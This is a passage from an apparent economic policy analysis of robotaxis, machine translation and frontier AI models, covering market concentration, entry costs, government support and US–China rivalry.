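Ford promised Argo $1 billion in 2017, and in 2020 Volkswagen added $1 billion in cash and a research unit valued at $1.6 billion. When Argo closed, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself.

Cruise got further and carried paying passengers in San Francisco. Then in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise lost its California permit and withdrew its cars across the country. GM ended the robotaxi programme a year later, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save over $1 billion a year.

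The table gives recent figures for the best-known robotaxi companies. The figures are not fully comparable, since some include cars that still have a person at the wheel.

| Company | Robotaxi fleet | Use | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | At least 3,600 (September 2026) | 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026 | Raised $16 billion in February 2026 |
| Tesla | More than 500, many with a human driver (January 2026) | No comparable figure | Paid for by Tesla's other businesses |
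| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 (May 2025) | 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026 | Paid for by Baidu |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | $17.8 million in robotaxi revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss of $68.7 million that quarter |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 (late 2026) | Over 17 orders per car per day in China in early 2026 | Net loss of about $46 million in the third quarter of 2026 |

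The figure for Waymo's fleet is the sum of Bloomberg's city estimates, as listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo's ride count, about 357,000 a week, comes from California's regulator, as cited by Hubbard. Baidu reports about 250,000 rides a week for Apollo Go, though for an earlier period. Tesla's number is a claim by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

Pony.ai's figures come from wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue comes to roughly $70 a day for each car it had at the end of September, and part of that revenue came from delivering vehicles to partners. WeRide's fleet and loss figures come from *WeRide Aktie* (2026). WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026) reports that the company spent over three times its revenue on research and development in the first quarter. So far, neither company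 has produced any rents for a government to gain by having it at home.

### A few driving systems and many fleets

Driving software costs about as much to develop for one city as for fifty, apart from local adjustments. This favours a small number of developers worldwide. Operating the cars is a more local business, like running buses, because a depot in Phoenix can't serve a fleet in Atlanta.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that riders in each of 100 cities spend $500 million a year on robotaxis, and that a company has to spend $20 million a year on depots, maps and staff in each city it serves. If those were the only fixed costs, each city would have room for five companies under the Cournot formula used earlier. If each company also had to spend $2 billion a year developing its own driving system and served every city, its fixed costs would be $4 billion a year, and the $50 billion market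 would have room for only three companies.

Fle
et operators that can buy a driving system avoid most of the cost of developing one. In Dubai, passengers can book a Baidu car through Uber or Baidu's own app, and a third company, New Horizon, looks after the fleet. Baidu and Uber say Uber has more than 20 self-driving partners. Uber benefits from having many because a single developer could demand most of the fare.

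A developer can also sell to carmakers. More than 100,000 production cars have WeRide's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while a person stays responsible. The London developer Wayve raised $1.05 billion in 2024 and planned to supply carmakers instead of owning a fleet. Such sales spread the cost of development over more vehicles and could keep more developers in business, but they could also make margins thin. CBT News' *China is closing the gap with U.S. on self-driving tech* describes driver assistance as a standard feature on affordable Chinese cars. It argues that this gives China an advantage in data, although nobody yet knows how much that data helps with removing the driver.

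The need for local approval prevents the company with the best system from quickly taking the world market. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years later, it had commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas, all in the United States. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that a California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, and that the company responded by stopping freeway rides nationwide.

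The industry therefore seems more likely to have a few developers in each region than a few worldwide, at least while the United States and China keep their markets largely separate. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* describes this regional split in 2025, with Waymo dominant in the United States and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai dominant in China. It also forecasts more competition, because many partnerships between developers and ride-hailing companies planned launches in 2026 and 2027.

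### Why China has more firms

China has other robotaxi developers besides those three. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, which supplies driver assistance to carmakers, received a licence in July 2026 to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. The ride-hailing company Didi and the carmaker Xpeng are also developing robotaxis. If high entry costs leave room for only a few firms, China seems to have more than the industry can support.

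One explanation is that entry costs less in China. The brokerage Soochow Securities expects the Chinese industry to be worth about $12 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. If that means annual sales, and each firm's fixed cost is about $210 million a year (WeRide's annualized research spending in early 2026), the Cournot formula gives seven firms. With Cruise's average spending of about $1.25 billion a year, it gives three. Both numbers are probably too high, because research budgets exclude city costs and the return investors want for the risk.

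Another explanation is that the weaker firms have not left yet. The United States also had dozens of developers before most of them gave up. Pony.ai had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). That was only $52 million less than three months earlier, and at that rate the money would last over five years. Its share price had fallen more than 70 percent since January, which would make it more expensive to raise more money.

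Public support may also keep the number of firms up, as it did in aircraft. *Compete, Don't Retreat* (Hart, 2025) describes support from every level of Chinese government for electric, connected and autonomous vehicles together, so it is hard to tell how much goes to robotaxis. China has dozens of electric car manufacturers, so a government that subsidises both industries is not choosing them for how few firms they can support.

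Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all want passengers in the Gulf and Europe. Competition among them would be a disadvantage if China wanted to shift profits from abroad. By Dixit's argument, China might earn more by taxing their exports than by subsidising them.

### The American ban on Chinese software

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected passenger vehicles. From model year 2027 it bans the sale of cars whose software for automated driving or outside connections has a close enough link to either country. A similar ban on connection hardware, such as modems, starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

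The department's concerns were data and sabotage. A connected car records where its passengers go and what is on the street outside, and Chinese law could oblige a company to hand over that data. Someone who controlled the software could also stop many cars at once. More than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Police thought a system fault was the likely cause, but sabotage could have similar effects.

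The rule also protects American companies from strong competitors. If that were its main purpose, it would probably cover German and Korean suppliers too, and it doesn't. The United States already had a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, but the tariff did nothing to stop a Chinese company from building a factory in Ohio. The rule closes that route, which would suit both security officials and American carmakers.

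The American industry still depends on Chinese factories. Waymo's newest model is a van built by Zeekr, part of the Chinese carmaker Geely, and Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States. This arrangement makes sense if the worry is who controls the software, but less sense if the worry is losing the supply of vehicles in a crisis.

### Congress and the case for a race

In February 2026, executives from Waymo and Tesla asked a Senate committee to loosen the rules on autonomous vehicles. A House bill that month, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year, instead of 2,500, from standards written for human drivers. It would also reduce states' power to set their own standards. The bill's main purpose is to help American companies expand, which it would do even if China had no robotaxis.

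Security is more prominent in a separate bipartisan Senate bill to ban Chinese connected-vehicle technology from American roads. The Commerce Department's rule already covers much of that technology, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than repeal a law.

*America's Innovation Advantage Hits the Adoption Roadblock* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), makes the case for a national race. SCSP advocates for a stronger American position in AI, so it has an interest in finding one. It argues that the United States has better technology but is losing to China, which makes most of the components, deploys vehicles at a fraction of the American cost and tests on a larger scale. American companies also have to deal with inconsistent state policies. NewsUSA's *American Autonomous Vehicles Hit a Roadblock* (2026) reports SCSP's further claim that the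 outcome will affect industrial robots, infrastructure and military systems.

The fleet figures partly support this. The three leading Chinese companies together have about 6,000 robotaxis, including some abroad, but Waymo, with at least 3,600, has more than any one of them. Dependence on Chinese components and possible military use are real problems, but both would remain even if robotaxis were a crowded industry with thin margins. So SCSP's argument is closer to Ding and Dafoe's dependency and infrastructure logics than to profit shifting.

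Others reject the idea of a race, or at least of a single winner. Cheng (2026), in *China enhances role in autonomous driving standards*, accuses the American executives of portraying China's progress as a "so-called direct threat". Cheng writes for China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, so the article is no more neutral than SCSP. Korosec, who has less at stake, accepts in *China leads global robotaxi race according to new industry scorecard* that China is ahead but thinks the debate ten years ago wrongly assumed there would be just one winner. Robotaxi companies in San Francisco and Shenzhen do not compete for the same passengers.

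### China's pilots and pauses

China's government has directed the industry through permits. In 2024 ministries chose nine groups of carmakers and operators for road trials of more automated vehicles. They also chose 20 cities to install roadside equipment that communicates with cars. City governments decide where robotaxis can run and when a company can remove the safety driver. Cities also hope to attract developers and their suppliers, so they, like Beijing, have a strong motive to build up the industry.

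China also restricts the industry on data security grounds. Only licensed Chinese companies can make detailed maps, so a foreign developer needs a local partner. Rules from 2021 require companies to store important vehicle data in China, and that year the Chinese military barred Teslas from some of its sites because of their cameras. Like the American measures, these help domestic firms.

The pauses in permits are harder to explain as racing. Regulators stopped approving new permits for several months in late 2024, after taxi drivers' fears of losing work led to protests in Wuhan, and again in April 2026, after the mass breakdown. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new tests or enter new cities, and Baidu had to suspend its Wuhan service. The Straits Times describes a government balancing safety and public anger about jobs against its wish to beat the United States. The delays affected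 Chinese firms, since no American company ran robotaxis in the country.

China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). A pause of about three months does little harm in an industry that takes decades to build, and another breakdown could have done more. Still, a government would have been reluctant to stop its own leading firms if it believed a few months' lead would decide who won the world market.

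### Europe and the Gulf as customers

European governments have an industrial motive to compete in autonomous vehicles but few developers of their own. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. It has a huge car industry to defend, but Volkswagen's robotaxi van uses a driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli company. Britain passed a law in 2024 and later brought the first commercial pilots forward to spring 2026. Its government hopes the industry will create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. Britain has a plausible national champion in Wayve, but it has also let Baidu test in London. Baidu and Lyft plan to carry passengers there from 2027, and Waymo also wants to operate in the city.

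Croatia tried to develop a national champion in robotaxis but ended up buying the technology from abroad. Verne, which is linked to the sports-car maker Rimac, received nearly €180 million in European Union money to develop a robotaxi service. When the service opened in Zagreb in April 2026, it used Pony.ai's driving system. Croatia still gets the jobs in operating the fleet, but Pony.ai keeps the knowledge that would be hardest to replace.

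European policy has been slower to address security. EU rules from 2022 dealt mainly with whether automated cars drive safely, and limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in several sectors, including connected vehicles. Those powers could eventually be used to shut out Chinese systems over concerns about data and sabotage. Meanwhile, Spain has given WeRide and its partners a nationwide operating permit.

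Dubai wants a quarter of all trips to be autonomous by 2030. Its transport authority's stated goals are safer roads, lower emissions and a more efficient network, all of which it can pursue with imported cars. In Abu Dhabi, Baidu reports that a local company, AutoGo, is running vehicles that use Baidu's technology, starting on one island. This gives the emirate some of the operating business without the cost of developing a driving system. Neither emirate has shown much concern about Chinese control of the software, but a city would have good reason to worry if a quarter of its trips depended on one foreign supplier.

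Like the third country in Brander and Spencer's model, the Gulf states gain when foreign governments subsidise rival firms. Passengers in Dubai can already choose between Baidu and WeRide, and competition between the two should keep fares down.

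## Machine translation: many suppliers and little rivalry between states

In 2025 a group at the University of Amsterdam used a fairly small open-weight model to translate English into Chinese about as well as the best models from Google and OpenAI. Anyone can download and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but no university could have matched Waymo's self-driving cars by using one.

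The result comes from an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where professional translators mark the errors in each system's output. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Participating teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added well-known language models and online translation services.

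### Why entry is cheap

A translation system learns mostly from parallel text, the same text in two languages. For widely used languages, much of this is free. The European Parliament and the United Nations publish their proceedings in several languages, and researchers have collected many more examples from the web. The WMT competition's organisers list the main collections and give entrants a tutorial on adapting an open translation model (WMT, 2026).

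Most entrants start with someone else's model. In 2025, 23 of the 36 teams trained an existing model further, and eight only wrote instructions for one. In 2024 the translation company Unbabel and its partners adapted Meta's Llama 2 to ten languages. Further training of the smaller version took about 80 days of graphics processor time. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $4,000, although the researchers' salaries would have cost far more.

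Finished translation models can also be small. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, presents open models with 1.8 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, the smallest of which can run on a laptop.

Intento (2023), a company that helps businesses combine translation systems, counted 48 vendors. Of the 37 systems it tested, 23 were the best for at least one combination of language pair and subject. Intento tested 46 translation systems and language models for *The State of Translation Automation 2025* (2025).

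In 2025 the list prices of dedicated translation services ranged from $10 per million characters (roughly two novels) at Microsoft to $25 at DeepL, a German company, with Google at $20. Language models can be much cheaper. Their providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a million characters of English is about 250,000 tokens. At the prices in LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation*, translating a million characters costs about $9 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 27 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9 cents with Tencent's previous translation model, assuming the output is as long as the input.

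Models that reason before they answer cost more. Translating the main 2025 test set cost $251 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned first. It cost $32 with GPT-4.1 and $2.50 with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, neither of which did.

A customer sends text and gets text back, so changing supplier may take only a few lines of code. Sinitsyna (2025), in *It's not about the MT engine anymore*, argues that the choice of engine no longer decides the outcome. She works for Intento, which sells the software around the engines. Professional users still have some reasons to stay with a supplier they have tested. For example, one broken formatting tag can crash a video game.

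### How far ahead the best systems are

The table shows the translators' average scores out of 100 for translation from English in the 2025 competition. Different people rated each language, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Into | Best system | Second | Fifth | Tenth | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
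| Italian | 79.4 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.7 | not rated |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 92.6 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 51.7 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 39.9 | 87.5 |

For Ukrainian and Chinese, users might not notice a switch from the best system to the tenth best. Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, had very few good systems. Translation is therefore like a commodity in some languages and close to an oligopoly in others. The scores for Maasai, an East African language, are of little use because the raters rarely agreed with each other and even the human translation got only 9.6 points. No system reached 10.

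Large language models also lead the 2026 evaluations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking across 21 language pairs, with strong general-purpose systems near the top and small open models near the bottom. LLM Reference lists similar results from the human evaluation, with an average rank of 8.6 for GPT-5.5, 22 for Google's open Gemma 4 31B and 39.8 for OpenAI's smallest open model. Ranks can exaggerate differences in quality, since ten nearly equal systems still occupy ten places.

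Automatic scores are less reliable. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares a new open-weight model from the company Cohere with its rivals. Cohere's model scored 83.6 on one measure, compared with 81.4 for DeepL and 68.2 for Google Translate, but on another measure and an older test set, all three were within about a point of each other. Kocmi also helps to organise WMT, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

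Tencent claims that, of the models it tested without reasoning, its own 30-billion-parameter model scored highest, with 88.5 points to the runner-up's 88.0. Two models assigned these scores automatically, and one of them was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which itself came first overall when tested with reasoning. In 2025 a system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model led almost every automatic ranking but did less well when people judged the translations. A model trained to score well with an automatic judge may learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly.

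### The Cold War programmes

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both paid for research on machine translation, which counts against the claim that low entry costs keep states from racing over it.

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its developers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years.

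By the end of 1955, a Moscow group had used a computer to translate English into Russian, and other Soviet institutes started their own projects. American researchers cited this work when they asked for money. The CIA, the armed services and the National Science Foundation had spent nearly $20 million on machine translation by the mid-1960s.

Entry was expensive at the time, and IBM built only 19 computers of the type used in the demonstration. But industry structure does not explain the spending well. Governments were almost the only buyers of machine translation, so there were no profits to shift from one country to another.

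Intelligence needs are a better explanation for the limited rivalry. Each government wanted to read the other's science, so the Americans worked mainly on translating Russian into English, and the Soviets put much of their effort into translating English into Russian. A Soviet program for reading English did not make an American program for reading Russian any less useful, so neither side had to be first to benefit.

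In 1964 the American agencies asked for a review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used around 300 in a typical month. The committee recommended research in linguistics and better tools for human translators.

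The Lingua File (2013), a language blog, recounts the committee's complaint that Georgetown's output was worse than ten years earlier. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the later program had to translate text not chosen to suit it.

Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the review ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. Khlyustova, in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish*, describes the pessimism about machine translation as mainly American. The committee compared the machines with the human translators it could hire. If the United States had mostly wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, continued Soviet research would have been a reason to carry on.

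The US Air Force still needed to read Russian after research funding was cut, so it kept translating by machine and installed a new system, Systran, in 1970. After the attacks of September 2001, the American military research agency DARPA funded work on Arabic and Chinese. American funding seems to have followed the languages that intelligence agencies needed to read. It revived as computers became cheaper, the opposite of what we would expect if high entry costs drove it.

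### What public translation services are for

The European Commission began using Systran in 1976. Its current service, eTranslation, dates from 2017 and is free for public administrations and small businesses in the EU, among others. One of its purposes is to keep documents confidential, and officials who use it keep their texts on systems that the Commission controls. In 2017, by contrast, the Norwegian oil company Statoil found that texts its staff had pasted into a free translation website, including dismissal letters and contracts, were appearing in Google searches.

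The other purpose is to cover all 24 of the EU's official languages. Maltese has only about half a million speakers, so a company would earn little by translating it well. The Commission built a service for European users rather than one to sell abroad. If it had mainly wanted a European firm to beat Google, it could have subsidised DeepL.

India's government launched Bhashini, a translation programme, in 2022 to make online services available in the country's 22 constitutionally recognised languages. It handles speech as well as text, which helps people who cannot read. Volunteers contribute recordings and translations, and the programme shares data and models with other developers. A government trying to keep an advantage over foreign firms would have less reason to share them.

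Iceland asked a foreign company, OpenAI, for help with its language. A delegation that included Iceland's president visited the company in 2022, and Icelandic volunteers then helped to train GPT-4 in Icelandic. Researchers also support languages with even less commercial appeal. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), for example, presents an open system for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language into which Brazil had translated its constitution.

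The governments of India and Malta are filling gaps in the market, India with Bhashini and Malta with a Maltese translator. Better translation in one country does no harm to the other, so neither government has a reason to hurry when another country fills its own gap.

By contrast, Zarzana, Chen and colleagues (2023) say in *The Sino-American AI Competition* that competition between the United States and China is most apparent in language processing, in which they include translation. But their evidence is about chatbots and large language models, such as the 79 models that Chinese organisations had released since 2020. They also report that China's science ministry chose iFlytek, a company that sells translation, to lead the country's work on speech technology. That makes iFlytek a national champion, though for a wider field than translation.

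Governments can also support machine translation for surveillance. Tencent and iFlytek both offer translation between Mandarin and Uyghur or Tibetan. This could help speakers of those languages use public services, but it could also help the state monitor them. The state doesn't need better translation technology than other countries for either purpose.

### The language models underneath

Cohere's researchers write that translation has almost fully moved to large language models. All but one of the teams in the 2025 competition used them. The best language models outscored dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL on every task. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, makes this claim about language models in general, but one dedicated service, whose name the organisers concealed, beat Anthropic's Claude 4 in both Estonian and Icelandic.

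The many translation systems are built on far fewer language models, which are much more expensive to develop. Meta used nearly a hundred times as much computing to train the smallest Llama 2 model as Unbabel used to adapt it. The most popular starting points in 2025 were Alibaba's Qwen (seven teams), the European project EuroLLM (six) and Google's Gemma (four). *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry covering all 23 translation directions, in which language models produced several versions of each passage and then voted on the best.

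Suppose, with invented numbers, customers spend $1 billion a year on machine translation and each supplier has fixed costs of $1 million a year. The Cournot formula used earlier gives about 31 firms. If every supplier also had to spend $100 million a year developing its own language model, the number would fall to three. Translation can have many suppliers because a few companies pay for the models and then rent them out cheaply or give them away.

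A company cannot easily take back a model's parameters once it has published them, but it can decide not to publish the next version. This would do little immediate damage to translation in a widely used language. An open model with 9 billion parameters scored 84 in Ukrainian in 2025, only six points below the best system, but it scored 57 in Icelandic. Erlendur, a system developed in Iceland, scored 68, but it was built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic withdrew access, Erlendur's developers would have to find another model, and only Google's and OpenAI's did as well or better.

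This gap may be closing. On 64 less widely used languages, Tencent's largest open translation model scored about 92, while the leading closed models scored 93 to 95. Human judges have yet to confirm those figures. If they do, a small country could run a good translation service on its own computers without building its own language model, although it would still depend on a foreign company to publish improvements.

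Governments compete more over language models than over translation. The EU has helped fund EuroLLM and a larger project, OpenEuroLLM, and in 2025 India chose the start-up Sarvam to develop a "sovereign" model. Translation is one use of such models, but a large part of the case for funding them is independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

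## Frontier AI models: concentrated, costly and quickly imitated

Governments that pay for their own language models are trying to enter an expensive industry. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time, probably costs billions of dollars to develop, and only a few companies make one. In that respect, frontier models resemble the driving systems in robotaxis. But competitors tend to match each new model within months, and some then give theirs away, which makes the industry more like translation.

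Frontier models also depend on other industries, from chipmaking equipment to data centres, and some of these have far fewer suppliers than others.

### Suppliers at each layer

Most of the figures in the table come from Dale's *Sovereign AI in 2025* (2025) and the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026).

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Share or number | Home countries |
|---|---|---|---|
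| Chip-making equipment | ASML | Only seller of the most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | A handful, with TSMC far ahead | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, Huawei | Nvidia has about 80% | United States, China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 65% of the cloud market between them (2024) | United States |
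| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 8 developers offer the best quality at some price (2026) | United States, China |
| Open-weight models | Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | At least half a dozen serious developers | Mostly China, also France |
| Applications | Thousands of companies | No reliable count | Most countries |

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits on silicon. China's lithography company, SMEE, is well behind. oiip reports that former ASML engineers have reverse-engineered one of these machines in a Shenzhen laboratory, though in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked.

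Nvidia and Huawei design accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its accelerators, and Huawei relies on the Chinese company SMIC.

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips and which markets are counted. Google designs accelerators for its own data centres, and chips that a company makes for itself may not appear in sales figures. Huawei has a small share worldwide but about 75 percent of the Chinese market, according to one estimate that Dale cites.

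The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American, but many of their data centres are abroad. Dale finds that governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia welcome new data centres as a step towards independence, even though foreign companies own them or help pay for them. The host country gets computers within its borders but may have little say over who uses them.

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Eight developers had a model on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning that no other model offered better quality at the same price or less. Three years earlier, two developers did. The frontier includes cheap models of modest quality, so fewer than eight companies probably compete to make the most capable model.

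Applications are the easiest part of the AI industry to enter. OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and within a year they had made more than a hundred thousand. Getting customers is harder, partly because Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that people already use.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Spending on computing for the largest models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. They write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though on these figures training would not cost that much until 2031. They add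 that the trend must eventually slow, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

Such estimates usually cover only the final training run. Developers also pay for earlier trial runs, data, and researchers' very high salaries.

The largest technology firms are spending far more than this on buildings and equipment. According to the OECD, the five largest in the United States spent $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives a higher figure for just four companies, based on their plans after the first quarter.

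Only part of this is a cost of entry. A company with twice as many users needs about twice as many chips to serve them, so those chips are closer to a marginal cost than a fixed one. According to figures cited by oiip, running models accounted for only about a quarter of the demand for data-centre capacity in 2025 but is likely to overtake training by 2030. Data centres are also less of a sunk cost than years of road testing, because a developer whose models fail can rent its computers to someone else.

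Revenue has grown quickly too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Axios reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, but its sources were unnamed. These company figures scale recent sales up to a full year, so they would overstate annual revenue if growth stopped.

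### How many developers the market has room for

Under the Cournot formula used earlier, the number of viable firms is about √(S/F), where S is what customers spend each year and F is each firm's annual fixed cost. Suppose customers spend $150 billion a year on models from all developers, a little more than the highest estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Developers publish little about their fixed costs, so the table uses three assumptions for F.

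| Annual cost of staying at the frontier | Firms if the market is $150 billion | Firms if the market is $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (slightly more than one training run on the long-term trend) | 5 | 10 |
| $20 billion (several runs, plus experiments and researchers) | 2 | 5 |
| $50 billion (a spending contest between the leaders) | 1 | 3 |

The world could therefore support anywhere from one to ten developers. A government would see a fairly open industry if it believed the first row, and a market that could soon close if it believed the last.

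Korinek and Vipra explain that rising costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is also growing. In 2024 they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. Revenue has since kept up with the cost trend. It grew about 35-fold from 2023 to 2026, counting only Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, while the cost of a training run grew about 30-fold if it followed the long-term trend. If F is the cost of one training run, the formula gives about five firms in both years.

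Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict roughly this. Sales growth may lead to larger models rather than more developers, in which case the table's second column is too optimistic.

The formula also assumes that firms compete on quantity. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 was closer to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut each other's prices. Many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, leaving little to pay for training. If that continued, the market would support fewer developers than the table suggests.

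On the other hand, some developers do not need to profit from their models. Google has its advertising business, and Xiaomi sells phones and cars. Investors have also covered years of losses at other companies. There could therefore be more developers today than the market can support, as happened in aircraft and probably in Chinese robotaxis.

### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The lag may be longer for some kinds of work, since a model can do well on public tests and still be less reliable in practice.

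A company four months behind the leader could be spending nearly as much, so the lag does not by itself prove that imitation is cheap. If spending on the largest models triples every year, the leader's spending four months ago was 69 percent of what it is now. Imitation is cheap only if better methods, published research or the leader's own outputs let the follower reach the same quality for much less.

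The leaders are also close to each other in performance. In November 2024, OpenAI ranked first and Anthropic fourth in the popular LMSYS ranking, which asks users to choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Their scores implied that users would prefer OpenAI's model to Anthropic's in only 58 percent of comparisons. By then, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every other model little more than a year before.

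The lead keeps changing hands. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its index on 7 September 2026, with 53 points each. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The OECD finds that models usually stay on its frontier for only a few months. But the lead can also change often in a duopoly, and two companies that keep overtaking each other may leave no room for a third.

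Xiaomi's best open-weight model scored 46.3 on the same index in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Models from two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, scored 45 and 44. Open-weight models are therefore close substitutes for each other but somewhat worse substitutes for the best closed models.

The OECD finds that, adjusted for quality, language models were nearly 80 percent cheaper in April 2026 than in January 2024, which means prices roughly halved each year. Competition may have contributed, but better methods and chips also make a given quality cheaper to supply. A developer whose costs fell as fast as its prices could keep the same margin.

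Customers' bills may not fall either. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more text than a chatbot answering a question. If a task requires ten times as many tokens and each costs a fifth as much, the total cost doubles.

New developers have reached the frontier, but doing so takes a great deal of money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model was among the world's top three. Mistral, the best-known European entrant, was worth $6 billion in June 2024, and Dale puts OpenAI's value at $300 billion a year later. Others gave up on the frontier. Germany's Aleph Alpha turned to selling software for operating AI. In the United States, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024 under a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs were an important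 reason for these deals.

For most countries, the availability of open-weight models matters more than which country leads. oiip argues that the United States and China are competing for first place, but that other countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without developing a frontier model.

### What imitation does to the return on a new model

A developer can learn from a competitor by reading its research or hiring its engineers. It can also train on the outputs of the competitor's model, which researchers call distillation. The developer sends that model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can replace much of the work of writing examples and finding out which kinds of answer succeed.

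In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small version of Meta's Llama model, on answers from OpenAI's software, and the early results seemed promising. But *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites a later finding that such models imitated ChatGPT well on general questions without matching the breadth and depth of its abilities.

Distillation has since improved. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The paper described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of them outscored OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, on several tests. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is easier than copying a competitor's from outside. A model trained only on another model's answers is unlikely to become much better than that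 model, so a company that wants to take the lead still needs to do its own research.

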